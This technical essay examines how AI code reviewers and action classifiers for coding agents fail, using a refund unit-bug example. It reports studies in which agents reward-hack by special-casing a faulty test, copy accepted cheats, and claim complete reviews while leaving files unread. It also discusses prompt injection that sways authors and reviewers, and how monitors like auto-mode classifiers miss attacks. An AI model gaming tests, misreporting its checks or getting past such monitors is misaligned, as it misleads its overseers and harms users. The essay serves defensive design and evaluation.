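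Some teams use a reviewer to keep the instruction file current. Cloudflare has one dedicated to this. For example, it objects when a change replaces the test framework or package manager without updating AGENTS.md. In about a month it made 6,878 findings, of which 18 were critical and 2,675 were warnings. Anthropic's reviewer also flags changes that make a statement in CLAUDE.md outdated. Both mainly catch a file as it goes out of date. They might have helped when the shop switched to cents, if the instruction file had stated the unit, but they are less likely to find a line that has been wrong for a year. Periodically checking the file's factual claims against the code and data would catch those older errors.

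### Where the reviewer's instructions come from

Giving the reviewer its own instruction file limits the harm one bad instruction can do, but in most current products the reviewer also reads the file that coding agents use.

| Review tool | Instruction files shared with coding agents | Instructions for review only |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot code review | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and others | REVIEW.md |
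| Anthropic's reviewer for pull requests | CLAUDE.md | REVIEW.md |
| Claude Code's local `/code-review` command | CLAUDE.md | None |
| OpenAI's Codex code review | AGENTS.md | A section of AGENTS.md |
| GitLab Duo's Code Review Flow | None | `mr-review-instructions.yaml` |

Vendors often encourage the two models to share instruction files. Anthropic's guide to running Claude Code on GitHub recommends putting coding style and review criteria in CLAUDE.md, which Claude also follows when it writes pull requests. OpenAI says Codex's reviewer applies the AGENTS.md closest to each changed file. This keeps irrelevant rules out of the review, but an error in a payments folder's AGENTS.md, for example, will reach both models whenever they work on payments. At GitLab, AGENTS.md applies to other agents but not to the review.

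Running the review in a new conversation does not stop the author and reviewer from sharing files and instructions. Until version 2.1.218 of Claude Code, the `/code-review` command ran inside the conversation where the author had been working. It now normally runs in the background with its own context, so the reviewer no longer sees the author's conversation, but it still follows the same CLAUDE.md.

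The version of the instructions that the reviewer reads also matters. A pull request has a base branch, which holds the approved code, and a head branch, which holds the proposed changes. In July, GitHub (2026) switched Copilot's reviewer from reading instructions in the base branch to reading them in the head branch, so that teams could try out new instructions before merging them. According to GitHub's current documentation, the change covers AGENTS.md and the reviewer's other instructions.

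A change can therefore alter the rules of its own review. Suppose the refund author notices that AGENTS.md doesn't mention money and adds "order amounts are in dollars" to it in the same pull request. Copilot's reviewer would then read the author's mistake as an instruction from the project. This can happen by accident, but someone could also do it deliberately to cause harm. For that reason, Anthropic's GitHub action now takes some of its configuration from the base branch, as OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* records.

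If a product's documentation doesn't make clear which branch the reviewer reads instructions from, a team can find out by opening a trial pull request that adds a harmless instruction, such as to write all comments in Spanish. If the reviewer follows the instruction, it is reading the head branch. In that case, a person should approve every change to the instruction files, and the team should merge these changes separately, before any code that relies on them.

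GitLab's *Customize review instructions for the Agent Platform* describes two useful safeguards. A team can name the people who must approve edits to the review file, and an organisation can keep common instructions in a separate project that the author may have no permission to change. The review file should directly include facts like the currency unit, because GitLab's reviewer works from a summary of any document that the instructions refer to. Two reviews of the same change can produce different summaries, and the reviewer silently skips a reference it can't resolve.

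### Existing code and comments

Authors imitate the code around them, and reviewers often count consistency with that code in a change's favor. If the shop's gift-card code already multiplies by 100, the author may copy it and the reviewer may cite it as a precedent. This usually shows up as the same bug in several places, so whoever finds a bug should have an agent search for others like it before fixing the first.

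A reviewer can question the old code too. Anthropic's reviewer has a separate label for bugs that predate the change. Anthropic also suggests requiring any finding about how code behaves to cite a line of source code, rather than infer the behavior from a name. A team could require the same evidence before the reviewer accepts a claim. Neither the function name `dollars_to_cents` nor a comment above the function would then count as evidence that its input is in dollars.

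This works less well when the same model wrote everything. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product in which Codex wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. If a model misunderstands the unit and writes both the page and the gift-card code, the two files will agree, but the second adds no evidence. To check facts about the outside world, the reviewer then needs something the model didn't produce, such as a bank statement or the payment company's records.

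### Tests

The refund author's test passed because it started from the same mistake as the code. The test used an order amount of 49.99, but the shop's database stores amounts in whole cents, so no order could have that value. A reviewer that ran the code on a few amounts from the orders table would have seen the problem. A reviewer should generally check where each expected value in a test came from, and be suspicious if the only source is the code under test.

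A faulty test can also lead a model to write wrong code even when it could write correct code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for specific test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer only for the input in the faulty test. Exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score is called reward hacking.

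One sentence in the instructions made a large difference. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Four of 68 cheated when agents worked in teams without that sentence and had no earlier work to look at. Many instruction files contain a similar sentence, such as "the task is done when all tests pass". It would be safer to also tell agents to report any test they believe is wrong, and to have the reviewer look for code that treats particular inputs as special cases.

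### How one agent's cheating spreads

Vaid mainly asked what happens when agents can see each other's work. Each agent could open a shared record that showed its teammates' code and labeled it "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

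In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own version of the code, so a search for duplicated lines would have missed the spread. Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw six neighbors' work and none of it was labeled "accepted". On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on a second, every agent followed the rule.

In another experiment, a reviewer running on the same model as the workers replaced the automatic labels. It approved only one of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all labeled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 later workers that saw one (about a third) cheated too.

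The result is also encouraging for same-model review. The code plainly broke a written rule, and the reviewer could see this in the code without knowing anything the author didn't. Catching the mistake about the yen would require knowledge the author lacked.

Vaid suggests accepting work only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see, and making sure warnings reach other agents before the work is accepted. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was marked "accepted". A later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid did not test removing rejected work from view, which seems the obvious remedy. A team can do this easily by keeping rejected changes out of the folders that agents search.

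How far this applies to ordinary software work is uncertain, because every problem contained a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid did not test whether a reviewer becomes more lenient after seeing cheats that others have accepted. In at least one similar incident outside such experiments, unwanted behavior seems to have spread between OpenAI's agents through a shared message board, though the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says it is unclear how strongly it spread.

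### Saved notes

Notes seem to pass on less cheating than a conversation does. Agents that stayed in the same conversation cheated on the next problem in 70% of cases after seeing an accepted cheat, and in 32% after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Notes can pass on a false fact, or a true one without its context. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, found an example in a system that searches for proofs of an open problem in coding theory. One model wrote proof attempts, and three models from different developers reviewed any that it claimed had succeeded. Another model then extracted lemmas (small proved statements) from the attempts and reviews and saved them in a library for later attempts.

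No attempt got every reviewer's approval, so every review counted as a rejection. Yet 24 of the 93 lemmas added to the library came from those reviews. One reviewer had pointed out that an attempt's arithmetic gave 4/9, not 5/8. The library stored this as an established result, with no sign that it came from a refutation. The correction may well have been right, but it applied only to the equation in that failed attempt.

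These lemmas did get back to the authors. Of the 1,469 answers the library gave to later queries, 174 cited at least one of the lemmas. Most of those 174 went to a run that had produced no reviews itself and got the lemmas from other runs. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this made any proof worse.

The same thing could easily happen in the shop. A reviewer writes "if the amount is in dollars, multiplying by 100 is correct", and a program that condenses reviews into notes saves "multiplying refunds by 100 is correct". The next author and the next reviewer both find the note.

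A wrong verdict can also persist. In three cases, Google's Gemini approved an attempt that GPT-5.4 rejected. If Gemini had been the only reviewer, the system would have saved each attempt as a solution to the open problem. The system also stored ten reviews as rejections although the reviewer had returned an error or nothing readable. A team's records should distinguish "rejected" from "not reviewed" so that a later agent can tell them apart.

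Replies to a review can have the same effect as notes. When a developer updates a change, Cloudflare's reviewer gets its earlier comments and the replies to them. It treats a finding as settled if the developer answered "won't fix" or "acknowledged". That is sensible when a person has considered the finding, but if the author model writes the reply, a mistaken reply can keep the finding out of every later round.

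Xu and colleagues suggest either extracting no notes from reviews or labeling each note with its origin and purpose, such as "found while refuting attempt 12", and showing the label whenever an agent retrieves the note. They also suggest marking notes as provisional once reviewers reject the work they came from. For code, the simplest rule is that a reviewer may use a note to decide where to look but must confirm it in the code or the data before relying on it.

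### The refund under three arrangements

Suppose a customer orders the same headphones and pays $4.99 for shipping. The database stores the total as 5498 cents, including 499 for shipping. The request again says "the order total", but the staff want shipping left out, so the payment company should receive 4999. The author trusts the page on units and takes the request literally, so its code sends 549800, a refund of $5,498.

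With full access, the reviewer can read everything the author read. If it looks up the unit on the page, it approves the multiplication. It could also open the orders table, or the code that prints receipts, and discover that the page is wrong, but a page about units is the obvious place to look. Telling the reviewer to check units against stored data would take little effort and make it more likely to find the error. That instruction would not help with the shipping, because the code does what the request asked for.

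If the reviewer sees only the change, the page can't mislead it directly. But the reviewer may still approve the change because the code and the test agree, since the code multiplies by 100 and the test turns 49.99 into 4999. A more careful reviewer would rightly ask whether the stored amount is in dollars, but it couldn't find the answer. If the author replies with a link to the page on units, the page misleads the reviewer after all. The reviewer would also have to ask about the unit in every other change that involves money, and the shipping error would still pass.

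In the third arrangement, the reviewer has full access and a specification that the shop's finance staff keep where the author can neither read nor edit it. The specification includes a few past refunds that the staff worked out by hand. One was for an order stored as 5498, including 499 for shipping, and the shop sent the payment company a refund amount of 4999. The reviewer runs the author's code on that order and gets 549800. After the author removes the multiplication, the code gives 5498, which is still 499 too much, so the reviewer also finds the shipping error.

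This works because the example comes from a real order and from people who know what the shop wanted. A separate specification would help little if someone had written it from the page on units. A sentence such as "refund the price of the goods in full" would catch the shipping error but not the wrong unit, because it contains nothing about how the database stores money. If the shop starts refunding shipping, the reviewer will reject correct code until somebody updates the examples, but people will notice that quickly.

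For refunds, the third arrangement is worth the staff's time. For most other changes, full access with an instruction to check facts against data is probably enough. The shop can give the author the refund policy too, since that might prevent the shipping error. It should keep some of the worked examples for the reviewer alone, because an author that has all of them could write code that works only for those orders.

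## Keeping injected text from misleading both models

The shop's page on units was wrong by accident, and the orders table still contradicted it. Injected text can also mislead both models, but an attacker chooses it because it makes them fail. The attacker can test many versions on the same products the team uses and keep the one that works.

Miss rates measured on ordinary errors therefore don't predict how well a reviewer will handle injected text. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, about 3% of all tasks ended in an accepted error. Someone who could choose the tasks would choose only hard ones, which would raise the rate to 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

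An attacker can also create new hard cases. If each version of a text independently has a 1% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 versions will work. A test that drew versions at random would still show a miss rate of 1%.

Planted text can mislead a model that reviews code as well as one that writes it. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that such text misled both Claude Code and Codex when they were checking the security of other people's software. A fresh session removes a model's bias towards code it wrote under the influence of planted text, but the new session can still be misled if it reads the same text.

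A team can go further and keep the text away from the reviewer. Anthropic has done this in a reviewer that judges an agent's actions, such as running a command or sending data, before they take effect.

### Judging an action without the text behind it

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic concluded that many had stopped paying close attention. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier allows or blocks each action instead. The classifier is a language model, at first Claude Sonnet 4.6.

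According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands and requests it proposes). The software removes the agent's prose and all tool results, including the contents of files and web pages, from the classifier's input.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose because the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming the user had already approved the action. It removes tool results because hostile text enters through them, and it argues that the classifier rarely needs them. Suppose a line in the payment company's setup guide causes the shop's agent to send customer records to an outside address. The classifier reads a request to set up refunds and a command that sends customer records elsewhere. It can block the command without knowing what the guide contained.

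Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it read the agent's messages and the tool results as well, it did worse on a set of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more chance to influence the classifier. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. These comparisons support Anthropic's choice of inputs for catching an overeager agent, but they don't measure how much that choice helps against injected text.

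The main drawback is that the classifier can't check where a value came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a specific job number, the agent may have looked the number up or made it up. Similarly, if an employee asks the agent to process yesterday's returns and it orders a refund of $4,999, the classifier would have no record of what the customer paid.

Without these results, the classifier can also block harmless commands. *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's current documentation for the product, gives the example of a command to delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable. The classifier blocks the command if the variable's value was never assigned in the part of the conversation it reads. The agent can legitimately get past the block by writing out the folder's full name.

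### What the classifier misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached. Employees had refused some of them, and the company had flagged others afterwards. The classifier let through 17% of the 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second rechecks whatever the first flagged, using the same input but reasoning before it answers.

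| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions, so it can't catch one the first stage missed. It released about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of the overreaching actions the first stage had caught. That is probably a good tradeoff for a programmer who would otherwise turn the tool off. A team that runs agents near its payment system might prefer more interruptions.

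In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The classifier already had the user's words, so tool results would not obviously have helped.

The 17% miss rate is for an agent that was trying to help and went too far. An attacker would look for actions the classifier tends to allow, so the rate for injected text could be much higher. It could also be lower, since many attacks need an action plainly unrelated to the user's request, such as sending passwords to a stranger.

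### Context that Anthropic added back

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic. By August 2026, Anthropic had responded, mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

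Apollo then tested the new version of the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The March result, in which more context made the classifier worse, involved a different kind of context. Anthropic had tried adding the agent's prose and the full text of tool results, much of which an outsider could have written. The later additions are short facts about the environment. For example, before a command that could destroy unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the answer on. An attacker has far less room to influence that answer than to influence a web page.

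Claude Code still leaves tool results out of the requests it sends to the classifier. If the agent runs a command that shows a repository is public, the output doesn't reach the classifier, but a message from the user saying so would. A team can also have its own program attach a note to a tool result for the classifier to read. The shop could use this to report that a refund matches the amount the customer paid. The note should contain only what the program has worked out, because copying text from the tool result would again expose the classifier to any injected text. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the checking, so a team that depends on keeping tool results from the classifier should confirm that the servers also leave them out.

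The classifier now reads the project's CLAUDE.md, the same instruction file that the agent follows, so text in that file can again reach both models. Anthropic presents this as a convenience, because a rule such as "never force push" then guides both. But a bad line in the file can also mislead both, which is another reason to have a person approve changes to it. To guard against the same danger, Anthropic ignores any classifier rules in a project's own settings files, since a downloaded repository could otherwise supply its own exceptions.

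### A reviewer that reads tool results

Codex normally works inside a sandbox that limits the files it can change and blocks network access. It has to ask before doing anything outside those limits. In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a second Codex agent answers these requests instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

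Auto-review reads much more than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, it gets a shortened transcript that typically includes the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results.

| | Anthropic's classifier | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
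| Agent's actions | Yes, except lookups such as reading a file | Relevant ones |
| Tool results | No | Relevant ones |
| Other facts | CLAUDE.md and the state of the repository | Can look things up without changing anything, but rarely does |
| Actions that skip review | Reading files and most edits within the project | Anything the sandbox allows |

Auto-review can therefore often find out where a value came from. For example, if the agent looked up a job's number before trying to cancel the job, the transcript may include the lookup. But the reviewer may also read any text injected into a tool result.

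Trębacz and colleagues report the reviewer's recall, which is the share of dangerous cases it refused. It refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent was overeager and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that attempted to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When destructive deletions and tampering are included, the figure for prompt injections falls to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. On MonitoringBench, another set of test cases, the reviewer refused at least one action in 96.1% of the harmful sessions.

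The 9.7% of overeager cases that Auto-review missed can't be compared directly with the 17% for Anthropic's classifier, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions. The result for prompt injections suggests that a reviewer can usually read hostile text without being misled. But an attacker needs only one text that works, and OpenAI's own testers, both human and automated, found cases in which they could mislead Auto-review into approving a command.

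OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee of security or as protection against scheming, in which a model deliberately hides what it is trying to do. A scheming model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

In August, Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The results don't isolate the effect of withholding tool results, because the products used different models and only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models even without auto mode.

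The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed to have an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time. A score of zero on one set of attacks can be very weak evidence about the next attack.

### What withholding the text achieves

For injected text to cause harm through an action that goes to review, it has to sway the author and the reviewer then has to approve the result:

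P(harm) = P(text sways the author) × P(reviewer approves the resulting action)

Withholding tool results from the reviewer can lower the chance that it approves a harmful action, but not the chance that injected text sways the author. Suppose the text sways the author in 5% of attempts. If the reviewer hasn't read the text and approves 17% of the resulting harmful actions, 0.85% of attempts succeed. If the reviewer has read it and approves 80% of them, 4% succeed.

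The agent doing the work remains exposed to injected text because it has to read files and web pages. Anthropic tries to lower the chance that this text misleads the agent by using a separate probe to scan tool results before the agent reads them. When something looks like an attempt to take control, the probe adds a warning and a reminder of what the user asked for. An attack then has to get past the probe, sway the agent and produce an action that the classifier accepts.

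The classifier is also not fully separated from the text, because the text can still influence what the agent writes. This matters when an agent hands part of a job to a second agent. The second agent receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so anything the first agent asks for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task at the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user wanted. The classifier checks again when the second agent finishes, in case something misled that agent while it worked. If the classifier finds a problem then, the first agent still gets the second agent's report, but with a warning attached.

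### Why code review can't use the same separation

Action review can leave out the hostile text because that text is usually separate from the action under review. For example, a reviewer can check the command to send customer records without reading the setup guide.

In code review, the reviewer has to read untrusted text to judge a change. Any of the code, comments or documentation in a pull request may contain planted text. A stranger wrote the whole change if it came from an outside contributor, and even the team's own agent may have copied in part of a web page. The reviewer usually needs the rest of the repository too.

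Auto mode leaves most of this work to code review. The classifier doesn't check ordinary edits inside the project, partly because the team can inspect and undo them later. If a planted line in the guide leads the author to use the wrong refund formula, the pull request reviewer has to catch the error.

A team can still withhold the separable parts, such as the web pages the author fetched and the notes it saved, because the reviewer doesn't need them. If the reviewer needs to know how the payment company's interface works, a staff member can download the guide from the company and check it before the reviewer reads it. Stripping comments from the reviewer's copy of the code removes another place for planted text, but text can remain in names and in messages the program displays.

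The team can also limit the damage a misled reviewer can do by letting it comment but not merge. Merging is an action, so an action reviewer can judge it without reading the code. By default, Anthropic's classifier blocks Claude from merging a pull request that no human has approved, approving its own pull request, or turning off the project's automatic checks. If planted text persuades a code reviewer to recommend the new refund formula, the agent should still need a person's approval before the shop starts using it.

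## Adding checks that do not rest on a model's judgement

Most of the reviews described so far end with a model deciding whether something looks right. A team can add other kinds of checks, such as running the code, writing tests in advance, comparing results with outside records, having a program check a proof, or asking a person. Each of these can still rely on something the author also used, often the same wrong document.

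A check that misses most errors can still be the best one to add. Suppose an author makes 100 errors, and 50 of them come from pages that mislead every model that reads them. The reviewer misses those 50 and ten of the others, so 60 get through. A second reviewer that reads the same pages would cut this to about 52. Suppose the team instead compares amounts with bank records, which catches only 25 errors, all from the misleading pages. The comparison would miss 75 errors on its own, but when added to the first reviewer it leaves only 35. Wang and colleagues point out that what matters is how often the second check misses the errors that the first one missed.

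### What agents report about their own checks

In their November 2026 study of long-running agents, Wang and colleagues warn that a checker often has the same information as the agent it checks. They recommend that any claim of verification state what the checker examined and where. They support this with two sets of figures from other studies, both of which need some context.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested how twelve models reviewed sets of files, such as the code of a payments service. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap in its report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The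 researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce this behavior, so the rates would probably be lower for a small pull request.

A team can use the record of a reviewing agent's tool calls to check what it read, instead of relying on the agent's own account. Smyth and colleagues did this, and a script can do the same for every review.

For the second set, Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, made tools fail while six models worked through multi-step tasks. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When a tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%, they did so in only 58.8%. Wang and colleagues quote both figures but leave out the baseline, which is that agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which Kraishan had changed nothing. If agents raise such unrelated complaints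 equally often when a value is wrong, they noticed only about 44% of the wrong values. Telling the agents to check each result made no difference.

A check should produce an explicit error whenever it can, because an agent is more likely to react to a script that stops with "refund exceeds payment" than to a wrong amount in a log.

Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zanolini on AI monitors that approve payments. Everything that reliably fooled the monitors came through a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%.

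Wang and colleagues used an AI annotator to estimate which checks could have caught the error in their own 95 failed runs. A separate model that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught it in 74% of the runs, a comparison of the agents' beliefs with their environment in 43%, human review in 33% and tests in 21%. These estimates are opinions about what might have happened, and many of the runs involved answering questions, for which tests are hard to write. Still, they suggest that another model can be a useful check if it reads evidence that the agents doing the work didn't use.

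### Running the code and testing it

Running the code shows what it does, so the reviewer doesn't have to predict this from reading it. But someone still has to choose the inputs and recognise a wrong result. Given an order stored as 4999, for example, the shop's refund code requests a refund of 499900 cents and exits normally.

This is a logic bug, in which software breaks the unstated rules for how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A tool can treat a crash as a sign of trouble in almost any program, but it can't tell that an amount is wrong without knowing what the customer paid.

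A test supplies the missing expected value. Writing the test before the code keeps the author from copying that value from the code's output. This doesn't help if the author takes the value from the page on units, because the test would be wrong whenever it was written.

Tests that people wrote before the agent started are more useful. If one of the shop's old refund tests stores an order as 4999 and expects a refund of $49.99, the new code will fail it. The author may then decide the test is outdated and change it. To prevent this, the team can also run the approved versions of the tests and have a person confirm any change to an expected value.

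A program can also check itself while it runs. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) had 24 programmers write self-checks for the launch problem from the 27-program experiment. Each programmer first wrote checks from the specification alone, then added more to an existing program. The self-checks exposed faults that voting among 28 versions on a million inputs had missed, probably because self-checks can examine intermediate values, while voting compares only final results.

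The programmers in the experiment differed greatly in how effective their self-checks were. Some put a potentially useful check where it missed the error, and many checks reported errors that did not exist. Checks written from the specification were generally less effective alone than when combined with checks written from the code, so knowing the code helped.

The shop could add a self-check that stops any refund larger than the payment. But if the same author writes the check, the check may also multiply the stored payment by 100. The program would then compare 499900 with 499900 and allow the refund. The check has to get the payment amount from somewhere else, such as the company that charged the card.

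### Deciding what a program can check

A program can check some requirements but not others. It can check "the refund goes out within three days" by subtracting one date from another, but "the customer gets a reasonable explanation" takes judgement. A team with thousands of rules may want a model to sort them into these two groups.

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether models can identify which conditions a fixed procedure could settle and which need judgement. Four models from three developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, sorted 832 conditions from six collections into these two groups. Rhodes also varied the instructions and the wording, for a total of about 22,000 labels.

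GPT-4o and Llama classified conditions by whether a program could settle them, and they agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance, they often disagreed, and their errors went in opposite directions. GPT-4o classified 41 of these conditions as ones a program could settle, while Llama classified 145 that way.

On 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, the models made the same kind of error. By Rhodes's reference labels, 24 of these conditions needed judgement. GPT-4o wrongly assigned 17 of the 24 to a program, Claude Sonnet 15, Llama 11 and Claude Opus 7. Rhodes suggests that the rules look mechanical because they name fields such as `customer_consent_logged`. When all four models agreed that a program could settle a condition, they were right 97% of the time on the regulations but only 83% of the time on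 the agent's rules.

There are only 24 such conditions, so one label changes a model's error rate by four percentage points. The reference labels also came from a model, and the four models are old. But a newer reasoning model did even worse on the agent's rules, getting 22 of the 24 wrong. These mistakes are hard to notice later because once a program seems to enforce a rule, a judge no longer checks it.

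Rhodes first tried to validate the programmed checks by comparing their verdicts with another model's, but this didn't work. Agreement rose from 30% to 77% across groups of conditions, while the share of conditions that a program could settle stayed the same. The replacement method does not rely on a model's judgement. It accepts a check only if the check reads data the agent can't write, responds when that data changes, and gives the same verdict when only the wording changes. This removed most of the conditions that the models had wrongly agreed on, but left fewer conditions for programs to handle.

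The data requirement is useful even without the rest of the method. A check that a refund is marked `approved` is worth little if the refund agent fills in that field itself.

### Comparing with outside records

A bank statement is data that the shop's agents can't write. Before switching to the new payment company, the shop can run the new code on the orders that customers returned last month, without sending any money. The old system has already refunded these orders, so the shop can compare the new code's refund amounts with what the statement shows actually left the account. Comparing two separate records of the same events is called reconciliation.

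| | Author's test | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 49.99, which the author made up | 4999, from the orders table |
| Expected refund | 4999 cents, based on the page on units | $49.99, from the bank statement |
| Refund the code requests | 4999 cents ($49.99) | 499900 cents ($4,999.00) |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Both numbers in the author's test depend on the page on units, and the reconciliation uses neither.

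The result of the check depends on which record it uses. The statement shows a payment of $54.98 and a past refund of $49.99 for the order that included $4.99 for shipping. Suppose the author has fixed the unit but still refunds the shipping. The refund of $54.98 would pass a comparison with payments but fail a comparison with past refunds. Neither comparison would reveal the mistake about the yen unless someone had returned an order paid in yen that month.

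Past records can also contain mistakes. If the old system refunded too little, correct new code will fail the comparison, and someone will have to find out why. The author shouldn't decide the cause alone, because a difference by a factor of exactly 100 looks like a conversion error in the comparison script, and the author might wrongly change the script. The team should keep the script and the bank data where the author can't change them. The script can report only the mismatches, so no model needs access to the full statement.

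### Machine-checked proofs

A test covers the cases someone thought of, while a proof can cover every possible input. A model writes a precise statement about a program and a proof of it in a formal language, and a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) points out that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that is itself verified and does not share the model's errors.

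Proofs about real software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A proof checker can check all of them, which nobody could do by hand.

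The weak point is the statement being proved. If Claude misunderstood what a library should do and stated the wrong property, the proof could be valid and the library still wrong. The project reduced this risk by starting from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to look for failures. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved them.

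Those statements are fairly modest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says they cover particular entry points in each library, inputs under 64 MB, and a simplified model of the processor and operating system. Within those limits, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, but the refund code could meet that standard and still pay out $4,999.

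To prove that the code refunds the right amount, someone must first state what that amount should be. The shop's author would probably write that, for every order, the refund in cents equals the stored amount times 100. The code does exactly that, so the checker would accept the proof even though the formula is wrong. The author's test covered only one order, but the proof would cover every order, so it would make the code look much safer than it is.

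Models sometimes write the wrong statement. ScienceToStartup, summarising a test of Claude Code, reports that the tool's specifications were arguably valid for 98.8% of problems, but that a stricter comparison accepted only 81.3%. Those problems came with a description of what the program should do, whereas the description available in the shop was wrong.

People can make this kind of mistake too. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a mistake in what the proof took for granted made one theorem weaker than intended, though Claude had proved the stronger version anyway. Succinct found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the formal material easier for people to review.

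The statement is safest when it comes from outside the project. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. No published standard covers the shop's refunds, but the finance staff can read and approve a sentence such as "no refund exceeds what the customer paid". Someone also needs to check how the formal version defines "paid".

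### Human review

A person may know things that aren't in any file, such as the switch to cents, and almost anyone at the shop would question a refund of $4,999 for a pair of headphones. But they have to see the amount and be paying attention.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, yet they resolved 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

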